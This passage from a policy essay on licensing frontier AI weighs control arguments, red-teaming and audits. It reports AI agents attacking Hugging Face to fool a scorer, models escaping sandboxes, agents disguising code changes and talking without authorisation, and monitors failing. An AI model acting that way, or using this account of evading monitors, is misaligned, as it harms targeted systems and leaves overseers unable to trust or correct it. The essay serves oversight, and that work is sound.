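People also disagree about whether the models went rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system had found a way to cheat rather than gone rogue. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hobbhahn thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own.

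METR's evidence supports the cheating interpretation but makes it less comforting. Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined it anyway, while a few refused.

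The innocent explanation is troubling for a control argument, which has to hold against a model that is trying its best to cause harm. The safeguards failed against agents that were pursuing a better test score, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart its human reviewers. A hostile model of the same ability would presumably be harder to detect and do more damage.

The explanation does make some remedies more promising. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is useful evidence that OpenAI can reduce such behaviour, but a reviewer should count most of it towards an alignment argument, since a model determined to cause harm would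 not stop just because it was instructed to.

### Safeguards before release

A licence that covered only release would not have applied to this incident. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for public release, and the attack happened during a test that helps a developer decide which safeguards a release needs.

The behaviour began even earlier, in training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts earned rewards, which reinforced the behaviour. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during the run. Fortune reports that Anthropic has also traced its incidents partly to its training environments and has built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's. Monitoring during training can therefore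 stop an agent that is doing harm and show the developer what the model is learning before the model has learned it well.

To find out what a model can do, testers have to remove some restrictions, especially the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A licensing regulator who demands evidence about dangerous abilities is therefore asking the developer to run the model in one of its least restricted forms. The developer needs a control argument for the test itself before anyone knows how capable the model is.

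Testers do not have to remove every safeguard. A refusal filter lowers the score, but the score is unaffected by a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning or a barrier around systems the agent has no legitimate reason to reach. OpenAI could have left its reasoning monitors on and still measured the models' full hacking ability. A reviewer can reasonably ask an applicant to justify each safeguard it turns off for a test.

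### What the outside investigators could check

No law obliged OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Booth, and the company deserves credit for inviting outsiders to investigate. But it gave them a narrow task. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the quality of the company's response. They could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but say little about the premises of a control argument.

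According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation needs the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. In this case the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received most of the relevant transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and did not study its training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the omissions METR points out.

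The findings depended heavily on the investigators' access. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and the investigators did not receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until their third visit. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point. Jackson and Ford object that a company with so much at stake chose both the investigators and what they could see. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

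There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) recounts that these AI analysts sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. One did not make clear that the agent that disguised its change to Hugging Face's code had acted maliciously. A second thought the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

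METR saw no specific evidence that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out. The episode exposes a problem that even honest AI monitors can have. These analysts may have been capable enough to understand the attack and still adopted the attackers' excuses by reading their reasoning, without any collusion.

Some basic facts are still missing from the public record. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. The estimate that better monitoring would have given more than a day's warning comes from OpenAI alone. To check it, an outsider would have to run the monitors on the original records, count hits and false alarms, and determine how staff would have responded to the alert. OpenAI later let outside researchers attack its monitoring system, but METR's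 investigation of the incident did not cover any of these questions.

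## At what level of capability does control stop being believable?

More capable models will follow the ones that broke into Hugging Face, so a regulator needs some idea of when to stop accepting control arguments. Clymer and colleagues see two ways such an argument can fail as models improve. First, the model's stand-in in the tests may begin to beat the best safeguards a developer could practically run, which the test results would show. Second, the developer may become unable to show that its red team plans attacks as well as the model would. The test results would not reveal this, because the safeguards could still pass every test.

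### How a clean record can outlast the argument

A red team can try only the attacks it has thought of. Once the model plans better than the team, it has more and more options that the team has missed, but the test results look as good as before. They may even improve, because the developer fixes each weakness the team finds. The control argument can therefore lose its support well before anyone demonstrates a successful attack. If the red team cannot find such an attack, the model may still carry one out, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a validated sandbox.

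Safeguards can also fail visibly while the red team is still more capable than the model. A mediocre planner may beat safeguards that are badly built or too expensive to run everywhere. More money and better engineering can fix these problems, but a developer cannot easily hire people who plan better than the model.

Clymer and colleagues list three advantages for the red team: private knowledge of the safeguards, easier refinement of its attacks, and AI assistance. All three shrink as models improve.

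A company's private knowledge gives it less of an advantage over a model that works inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes an internal test called CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents, and has to find the cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. A model doing this job in practice would need similar access and might well read about its own safeguards.

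Repeated attempts also help the red team less if many copies of the model can share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did. A weak AI assistant may not close the gap, while one as capable as the model under review might deliberately withhold its best ideas.

Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer could still show that its red team is competitive with AI systems that produce superhuman work, since those systems might also produce superhuman plans for evading safeguards. They add that this is not certain, because a system cannot devote all its computing power to evasion, so it might be superhuman at its job and still be worse at evasion than a red team that does nothing but attack. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* puts the difficulty earlier, at about the level of human experts.

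### How far does control stretch?

Clymer and colleagues grade each kind of argument by how capable a system it can cover. An argument scores "moderate" if it covers systems able to automate at least half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. It scores "strong" if it still works for systems whose combined output humans cannot reliably judge. One of their examples is AI that produces thousands of pages of niche technical research a day, which few experts could assess.

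Clymer and colleagues grade inability arguments "weak" on this scale and control arguments "moderate" to "strong". Control arguments reach the middle of the scale because the red team may well keep its advantages there. Near the top, the red team may be outclassed, and monitoring becomes harder because people can no longer easily check the AI's work. Clymer and colleagues imagine AI systems making sweeping progress in biotechnology and suggesting long, inscrutable protein sequences for a machine to synthesise. All the monitors might fail at once on a problem that hard, and a human reviewer could not judge the sequence by looking at it.

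The grade marks the most capable systems for which an argument keeps at least "moderate" strength, and an argument of moderate strength makes the risk acceptable only in combination with other arguments. Even on this fairly hopeful view, control near the top of its range may be only one part of a safety case. The grades are also judgements that four researchers made in March 2024, and they are not based on experiments.

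A regulator would struggle to use "half of cognitive work" as a legal limit. That share is hard to measure for any particular model, and economic usefulness may be a poor guide to the skills needed to defeat safeguards, since a model could do a great deal of office work and still be very bad at concealing information.

### Useful, but too weak for a licence?

If an AI system outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, control could make it much safer and still fall far short of a high-assurance safety case. Such a case must leave very little doubt that the risk is tiny.

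Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the system would attack, and that an attack without safeguards would certainly cause a catastrophe. Safeguards that cut an attack's chance of success to 10% would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2%. Those safeguards would be well worth having, but 2% is still twenty times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration.

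Even excellent test results may not close the gap. Let *s* be the success rate the red team measured, *d* the chance that the red team was outclassed and the measurement is worthless, and *h* the chance that an attack would succeed in that case. The reviewer's overall estimate is then:

P(attack succeeds) = (1 − *d*)*s* + *dh*

If *s* is 0.01%, *d* is 5% and *h* is 50%, the result is about 2.5%, nearly all of it due to doubt about the red team. With a 20% chance of an attack, the total risk is about 0.5%, or five times the limit. Reducing *s* to zero would make almost no difference. To bring the total risk down to the 0.1% limit, the reviewer would have to be about 99% sure that the red team was good enough. That confidence is hard to justify when the opponent can outthink experts.

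This will be harder if such systems arrive within a few years, because developers will have to build and test their safeguards in a hurry. They will also need to protect the weights from the most capable states, which Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet do. Evidence about the system's aims might not help much either, since reviewers who started with different suspicions would probably still disagree after seeing it.

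Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work, but most of that help would probably come from the most capable of them, shortly before the dangerous system arrived. Someone would first have to show that these systems were not sabotaging the research.

One reply to this pessimistic argument is that a government could accept a higher risk. The system in the example above would pass if the limit were 1%. But the weights would still need protection from states, and a 1% chance of catastrophe per licence adds up quickly.

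An applicant could also combine control with alignment evidence. If each independently cut the risk by a factor of 10, together they would cut it by a factor of 100. But both may well fail together, because a model capable enough to surprise the red team might also be capable enough to behave well in alignment tests.

A more promising reply is that a regulator can change the timetable. A company that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore refuses to commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry. It would rather have third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A licensing system that covered every serious competitor would weaken the case for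 going ahead without adequate evidence, although it would not improve anyone's red-teaming.

### The companies' own thresholds

Companies already set capability levels at which they expect more evidence or stronger safeguards. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for stealth and situational awareness and two for the ability to do AI research. Anthropic's July policy has one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and another for automated research.

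| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What the company then expects |
|---|---|---|
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Without extra measures, Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments, and added safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable |
| Google: research acceleration | The model's use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A safety case and stronger security for the weights |
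| Google: research automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | A safety case and exceptional security |
| Anthropic: high-stakes misalignment | People rely heavily on a model with wide access and some skill at covert action, so that serious sabotage is plausible | A strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage |
| Anthropic: automated research | The model could replace all the company's research staff at up to five times the cost, or automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress | Similar evidence to a higher standard, and protection against states and malicious insiders |

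At its stealth threshold, Google may monitor the model's written reasoning on high-risk deployments. It can also accept the risk because the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations the risk depends on, which is an alignment argument. Google cannot accept the risk on that basis at the two research thresholds, where it has to judge that its mitigations, which may include alignment training as well as monitoring, have made the risk acceptable. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had called its misalignment levels exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

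Anthropic allows the argument to change as the risk grows. When serious sabotage first becomes plausible, a fairly simple case based on the model's limited abilities may be enough. Later the developer will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model can commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

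The monitoring rule OpenAI has used since the Hugging Face incident takes GPT-5.6 Sol as its benchmark, which makes it easier to apply than a definition of stealth. But the rule only sets a minimum for starting to monitor, so it can't be used to tell when monitoring stops being enough.

Google's and Anthropic's thresholds have the same gap, though Anthropic comes closest to filling it. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems may have done much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be good at manipulating evidence. It says reviewers should therefore consider that key evidence could be suspect. That would include the results of a control evaluation if AI systems helped run or analyse it.

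The thresholds are also weaker than legal limits. Google requires acceptable mitigations before release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold. Both decisions may be sensible, but an outsider cannot predict them from the written policy.

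### Where the models of late 2026 stood

According to the September system card, Anthropic's high-stakes misalignment threshold applied to Mythos 5.1, but its automated research threshold did not. The company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Its staff found that the model often stated guesses as facts when they were easy to check, exaggerated how complete its work was and kept trying actions that were not working. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85% on CoBench. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, the company's stronger internal model, scored 62.8% in August, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

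Results were less reassuring for the abilities that matter most to control. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, which it called weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In internal use, monitors caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

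A model can therefore become harder to monitor while remaining well below the threshold for automating research. A regulator that tracked only research ability would miss the change. METR found in the spring that four companies' AI agents could plausibly start an unauthorised deployment but not a highly robust one, which is closer to the evidence a control argument needs.

Humans lose the ability to judge a model's work in some fields before others. Specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 in biology found that it almost never invented citations, but sometimes misrepresented earlier findings in ways that only someone familiar with the field would catch. Volume can also make judging difficult, as it did for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Models may reach the top of Clymer and colleagues' scale first in specialised or very high-volume work, so a control argument could stop being credible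 for some uses of a model and remain sound for others.

### Abilities that could serve as limits

Covert reasoning is probably the best candidate for a capability limit where the safeguards include a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Schulz's argument for such monitors depends on the claim that the model cannot cause the harm without writing down its plan. A regulator could limit how often the model succeeds at harmless versions of the task when written reasoning is blocked, and how well it can keep a plan out of its reasoning when told to. Exceeding either limit would undermine a specific premise of the licence.

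Developers already run tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview assessed the model's opaque reasoning and its ability to keep secrets and to act carefully and decisively. The September system card adds a test of whether a model can deliberately take an action only very rarely, an ability that would let it pass most alignment tests.

A high score on any of these tests is much harder to dismiss than a low score, which supports a licence only if the developer can show that its elicitation worked.

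A limit on long-range planning is less practical than a limit on secrecy. Testers usually measure planning by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and their longest tasks are already too short to measure the best models. Customers also pay for long-range planning, so developers would fight this limit harder. And a group of agents that share their work may carry out a plan too long for any one of them.

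How much a model knows about its safeguards depends on the setting as well as on the model. A developer can keep security documents away from the model, and a regulator can check which files the model can access. But a capable model may still work out much of the design from its surroundings. Testers could train a copy of the model to describe the safeguards around it, then compare the description with the real design. If the description is accurate, the red team has lost much of the advantage of knowing things the model doesn't, and the regulator should stop counting that advantage in the applicant's favour.

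None of these abilities directly measures whether the red team is still good enough, but a regulator could also ask for the red team to be compared with a copy of the model, with each looking separately for weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic plans a similar comparison with human attackers. It wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its rules, than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

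The method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two separate catches can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both searches missed. If the human team finds *a* weaknesses, the model finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Suppose the team finds 20 and the model 15. If 12 are the same, the estimated total is 25, of which the two searches have found 23. If only 5 are the same, the estimated total is 60, of which they have found 30, leaving half still unknown.

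The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every weakness is equally easy to find. It underestimates the total if both searches find the same obvious weaknesses, and it cannot count an attack that the model devised but did not reveal. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to a small overlap, which suggests that many weaknesses remain, than to a large one, which suggests that few do.

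Both searches should also cover the whole set of safeguards. Three days after publishing its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. A regulator relying on the original wording could have overestimated how much the red team had tested.

Any capability limit must be set below the point where safeguards fail, because models may improve between tests. Google uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Nobody can calculate the right margin with much confidence. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not reliably predict such a margin and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Until developers can predict it better, regulators will have to compensate with wide margins and frequent retesting.

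### What should happen when a model passes a limit?

The regulator can first narrow the model's permissions. A model that has become too good at hiding its reasoning might still be safe for summarising documents, as long as it cannot change training code or send messages outside the company. People can check a summary against the original, and the red team has fewer routes of attack to consider. But the developer loses much of the model's value and will want to restore the permissions.

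Clymer and colleagues recommend expanding a system's use in small steps. If individual copies misbehave more often as use expands, the developer can notice the trend and stop. But copies that were waiting for a good opportunity might all behave well through the early steps and then act together. So a clean record under narrow permissions is weak evidence for restoring broad permissions, especially if the model has already shown that it can act covertly.

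The applicant could offer alignment evidence instead, but a model that has passed a limit on covert ability is the hardest kind to assess this way. Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of tests only partly undermines assessments of its alignment. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case a reviewer needs to rule out. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments that a model is not faking good behaviour as only "moderate", both in strength and in how capable a system they can cover. They think a conservative case of this kind for an advanced system will probably require fundamental research advances.

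If the applicant cannot narrow the use enough and has no convincing alignment evidence, the regulator should refuse the licence. The refusal would need to cover internal use as well as release, because the near-term sabotage that Anthropic worries about would happen mainly inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and how people judge their safety. It might also need to cover further training. Under Google's framework, a model that is too dangerous to use can still be developed further, which could improve the abilities that led to the refusal.

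## Can a control argument be made before the model has been trained?

A developer that applies for a licence to start a training run has no model yet, so its red team cannot measure the model's abilities or build a stand-in from it. The applicant therefore lacks the main evidence for a control argument. But it also has less to prove than an applicant who wants to release a model. Its argument has to cover only some months of training and testing at known sites, and no customers yet want the model connected to their own systems.

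The applicant can offer a conditional argument that the planned safeguards will hold against any model up to a stated level of ability, and that the developer will stop training before the new model passes that level. The applicant can test the first claim on existing models. The second depends on a forecast, and on the developer noticing in time if the forecast is wrong.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers explain, before they develop a model, why their safeguards would be enough if it turned out to be dangerous. It criticises Google DeepMind for apparently writing its safety cases only after assessing a model's abilities. OpenAI moved in the same direction as the recommendation after its models escaped in 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before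 any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because the complexity that comes with new levels of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### What an applicant can show in advance

Inspectors can examine the site's security before the training run starts. Security matters from early in the run, because a thief can steal a partly trained model. In 2024 Belfield noted that no company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. None was therefore likely to stop a cybercrime syndicate or a malicious insider, let alone a state.

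The applicant can also test the safeguards it will use during training. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions, so theft is the main danger. In reinforcement learning, it may run code and use other tools, so the developer has to contain and monitor it. A red team can put existing models in the training environment and tell them to break out. OpenAI did this before it resumed training on 1 October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Teams of AI agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also barred internet access.

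OpenAI ran that test itself, and outsiders may find more problems. BNN Bloomberg also reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

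A shutdown drill before training would cost even less. TechSpot reports that when a model escaped during training at OpenAI on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A drill on the same equipment might have exposed the fault before training began.

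### What it can only forecast

Clymer and colleagues suggest forecasting a model's abilities by extrapolating from how performance changes with computation, and leaving a comfortable safety margin. But a particular ability can appear quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the model's instructions), which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. According to the assessment, another change could conceivably alter the risk over a threefold increase or less. Since a frontier training run is larger than any before it, the applicant is always extrapolating beyond its data.

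The applicant also has to forecast whether its existing stand-ins will be as capable as the new model. It could test the planned safeguards against stand-ins built from its last three models and look for a trend. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time for the oldest model, 0.4% for the next and 1.6% for the most recent. If the rate quadruples again, the new model's attacks will succeed 6.4% of the time. An applicant who reported only the 1.6% figure would understate the expected success rate by a factor of four.

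A trend based on three points is weak, and the new model could far exceed it by finding a new kind of attack. If none of the stand-in models' attacks succeed, there is no trend, and the red team should weaken the safeguards until some do. Results like these can justify starting a training run, but the new model must be tested before the run is finished.

### From notice to approval

Belfield proposes phasing in government oversight of training runs. Developers would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, for independent assessors to comment on. Eventually they would need a regulator's approval before starting the run. Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small, because developers already plan such expensive runs carefully. To encourage compliance,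 governments could allow developers to accumulate the necessary chips only if they accept oversight.

Belfield's comparisons with rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments suit a control argument well. A launch authority considers where the debris would fall, and may require a means of destroying a rocket that leaves its course, but it does not need proof that the rocket will work. A biosafety committee can approve work on a poorly understood pathogen if the laboratory is built to contain more dangerous ones. But an AI model in training may become more capable, unlike a rocket in flight, and may search for gaps in the procedures meant to contain it, unlike a pathogen.

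### Where drug approval fits badly

Some people would rather copy how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. They argue that it works for medicines partly because the product is identifiable, the likely harms are well known and trials are hard to hide. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet but do not rule out that it could.

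Their first objection is that a drug is the same molecule in its first trial and its last, but developers and customers can modify an AI model in many ways that change its risk. The problem is worse during training, which changes the model continuously. A control argument avoids part of this problem, because the regulator can approve a set of safeguards and a maximum level of ability instead of a fixed model. The developer would still have to report any changes to the safeguards, which may be frequent.

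Carpenter and Ezell also point out that people may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms from AI, or even to imagine all of them. Assigning probabilities is less of a problem for control evidence, because the applicant assumes that the model will attack and measures how often attacks fail, and a red team can repeat the attacks thousands of times. But the difficulty of imagining every harm remains in full. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

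Drug regulators often approve medicines on surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as tumour growth for survival. Harmless proxy tasks are used in the same way in control evaluations. Researchers can check whether shrinking tumours lead to longer lives, and they still argue about how far to trust such measures. Proxy tasks can't be checked this way because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

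The objection about hidden tests applies especially to control evidence, because the developer runs the tests on its own computers. It could repeat an evaluation until its safeguards passed and report only the last attempt. Registering each evaluation in advance would help, as it does for drug trials. Promises of later evidence are also unreliable. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator should therefore demand the evidence before the next stage begins.

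Someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody. This difference strengthens the case for licensing training itself, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that approval might have to cover large training runs because of it. They also warn that learning by trial and error, which shaped drug regulation over most of a century, could be dangerous if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Belfield's gradual approach has the same problem.

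### A staged licence

The hypothetical licence below starts with a plan and requires new evidence each time the model's abilities or setting change.

| Decision | Evidence due | Result that stops the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | Site inspection, attacks on the safeguards by the best existing models, a shutdown drill and a forecast of abilities | An escape route still open, a failed drill, or no test before the model could outgrow the safeguards |
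| Begin reinforcement learning | First measurements of the new model, and attacks by a stand-in built from it | Abilities above the forecast range, or more successful attacks than the licence allows |
| Continue, at set points | New measurements and attacks, with a record of alerts and responses | Too little margin before the next test, missing records, or a failure to act on an alert |
| Use the model internally | A control evaluation with the access that employees would give the model | Too many successful attacks, even after the developer narrows that access |
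| Release the model | Tests of the safeguards for outside users, and the record of internal use | A serious harm that the safeguards would not prevent, or a plan to publish the weights |

The red team can first use the new model at the second decision, so the regulator should expect to revise its view of the plan then. Internal deployment needs a separate decision because the model leaves the closed training environment and may gain access to company code and messages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes a similar division between stages. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

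At the set points during training, the regulator needs a rule that accounts for how much the model could improve before the next test. Let *L* be the highest level of ability that the safeguards have been shown to withstand, *a* the new model's measured ability, and *g* the most it could plausibly gain before the next test. The run stops if *a* + *g* > *L*. Suppose the strongest stand-in that the safeguards have withstood can complete 40% of a set of covert tasks, and the new model might gain 10 percentage points between tests. The developer must stop once the model completes more than 30%. The developer can continue if a stand-in built from a saved copy of the new model is more capable than the earlier stand-in and still cannot beat the safeguards, because that raises *L*.

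*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes some comparable rules that OpenAI has adopted for itself. A colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. However, OpenAI's own executives hold all of these vetoes, whereas a licence would give one to somebody whose employer does not profit from the run.

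### Harm between test points

A model can do harm between two tests, and widely spaced tests leave it unexamined when it is most capable. Suppose a 90-day run uses computation at a steady rate, and the developer tests the model after an eighth, a quarter and half of the run, and again at the end. The computation used doubles from each test to the next, so the last two tests are 45 days apart. Weekly tests would close most of that gap, but a thorough attack on the safeguards can take longer than a week. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. The regulator could ask for quick automated tests every week and full control evaluations at a few set points.

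Even frequent tests cannot stop an attack that begins an hour after one of them. The safeguards have to work continuously, while the tests check whether the model is becoming too capable for them. Waiting for a dangerous test result before putting safeguards in place is therefore a mistake. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only once a model reached a "Critical" level of ability. The company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

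卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This rule alone would not have stopped the run on 20 September, because somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes. A licence should instead require OpenAI to follow its August rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff must pause a run unless they can rule out a real problem.

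### The cost of stopping

Halting a large run is expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a day of idleness costs $4.8 million. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the September escape, and a halt of that length would cost about $53 million at this rate. If a run has 12 test points, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm that halts training, the developer should expect 0.6 needless halts per run. If each lasted 11 days, the expected cost would be about $32 million, or roughly 3% of a run costing $1 billion.

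The estimate leaves out what the developer loses if a competitor gets ahead, so the real cost could be higher. It could also be lower, because the developer can use the chips for smaller experiments, as OpenAI did during its August hold. Developers can also test a saved copy while training continues, but the results apply to an earlier, possibly weaker model.

A developer may lose more by stopping training late than by stopping early. It can usually resume from a saved copy, but the model may already have learned behaviour that the developer does not want to keep. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September. Instead, it planned a fresh run with more alignment work. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company also would not restart until it had done further red-teaming and confirmed that it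 had closed the gap.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises schemes in which a developer must halt if outside auditors reject its case for deploying a model. He doubts that this kind of review would stop a company in time, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. A staged licence partly answers this objection, because the first decision comes before training and the allowance for growth, *g*, leaves some margin for stopping in time. But *g* is itself a forecast, and a sudden jump in ability could exceed it.

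Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. That pressure will probably be strongest late in a run, when the developer has spent most of the money. If the licence states beforehand which results require stopping, a bad score is harder to explain away. This helps much less with judging whether the red team is still a match for the model, because no score settles that.

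## How could a regulator check the safeguards?

A licence with stopping rules is useful only if outsiders can tell whether the developer follows them. Testing the model gives them little evidence of this. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Yet many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. An audit of a control argument therefore mostly examines how the company operates. It makes sense to find out where the company runs a monitor before measuring how well it works.

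### Finding everything the licence covers

The auditor starts with a list, which the developer has to write, of every place where the developer runs the model and the safeguards that apply in each. The list should include training runs, tests, internal tools and contractors' accounts, but the developer might leave out whatever it considers unimportant. OpenAI had reasoning monitors but did not run them on the tests from which its agents escaped. The agent that deleted running jobs at Anthropic was working in an area the monitors did not cover.

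A regulator can check the list against the company's computing power. Suppose a company operates 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitored work accounts for 60 million and idle time and repairs for another 8 million, the company still has to explain 4 million. That is only about 6% of the total, but it equals more than 5,500 chips running all month, enough to run a great many agents.

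The auditor should also watch for changes in the rule that defines coverage. OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 used GPT-5.6 Sol as its benchmark, but the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October, uses the newer GPT-6 Astra. An auditor would want to know whether the new rule excludes any model that the old one covered.

### Comparing the running system with the tested one

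A control evaluation supports a licence for one configuration, which consists of the model, its permissions, the software around it, the monitor, and the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises an alert. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. Better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A routine software update could therefore invalidate a control evaluation even if the model stays the same.

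Much of the comparison can be automated. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The developer could give the regulator hashes of the model, the monitor and their settings on the day of the test, and an inspector could later recalculate them on an unannounced visit. If the hashes match, the files are the same, but the live system might be using different files, so the inspector should also send a harmless test action through it and see whether the monitor reacts.

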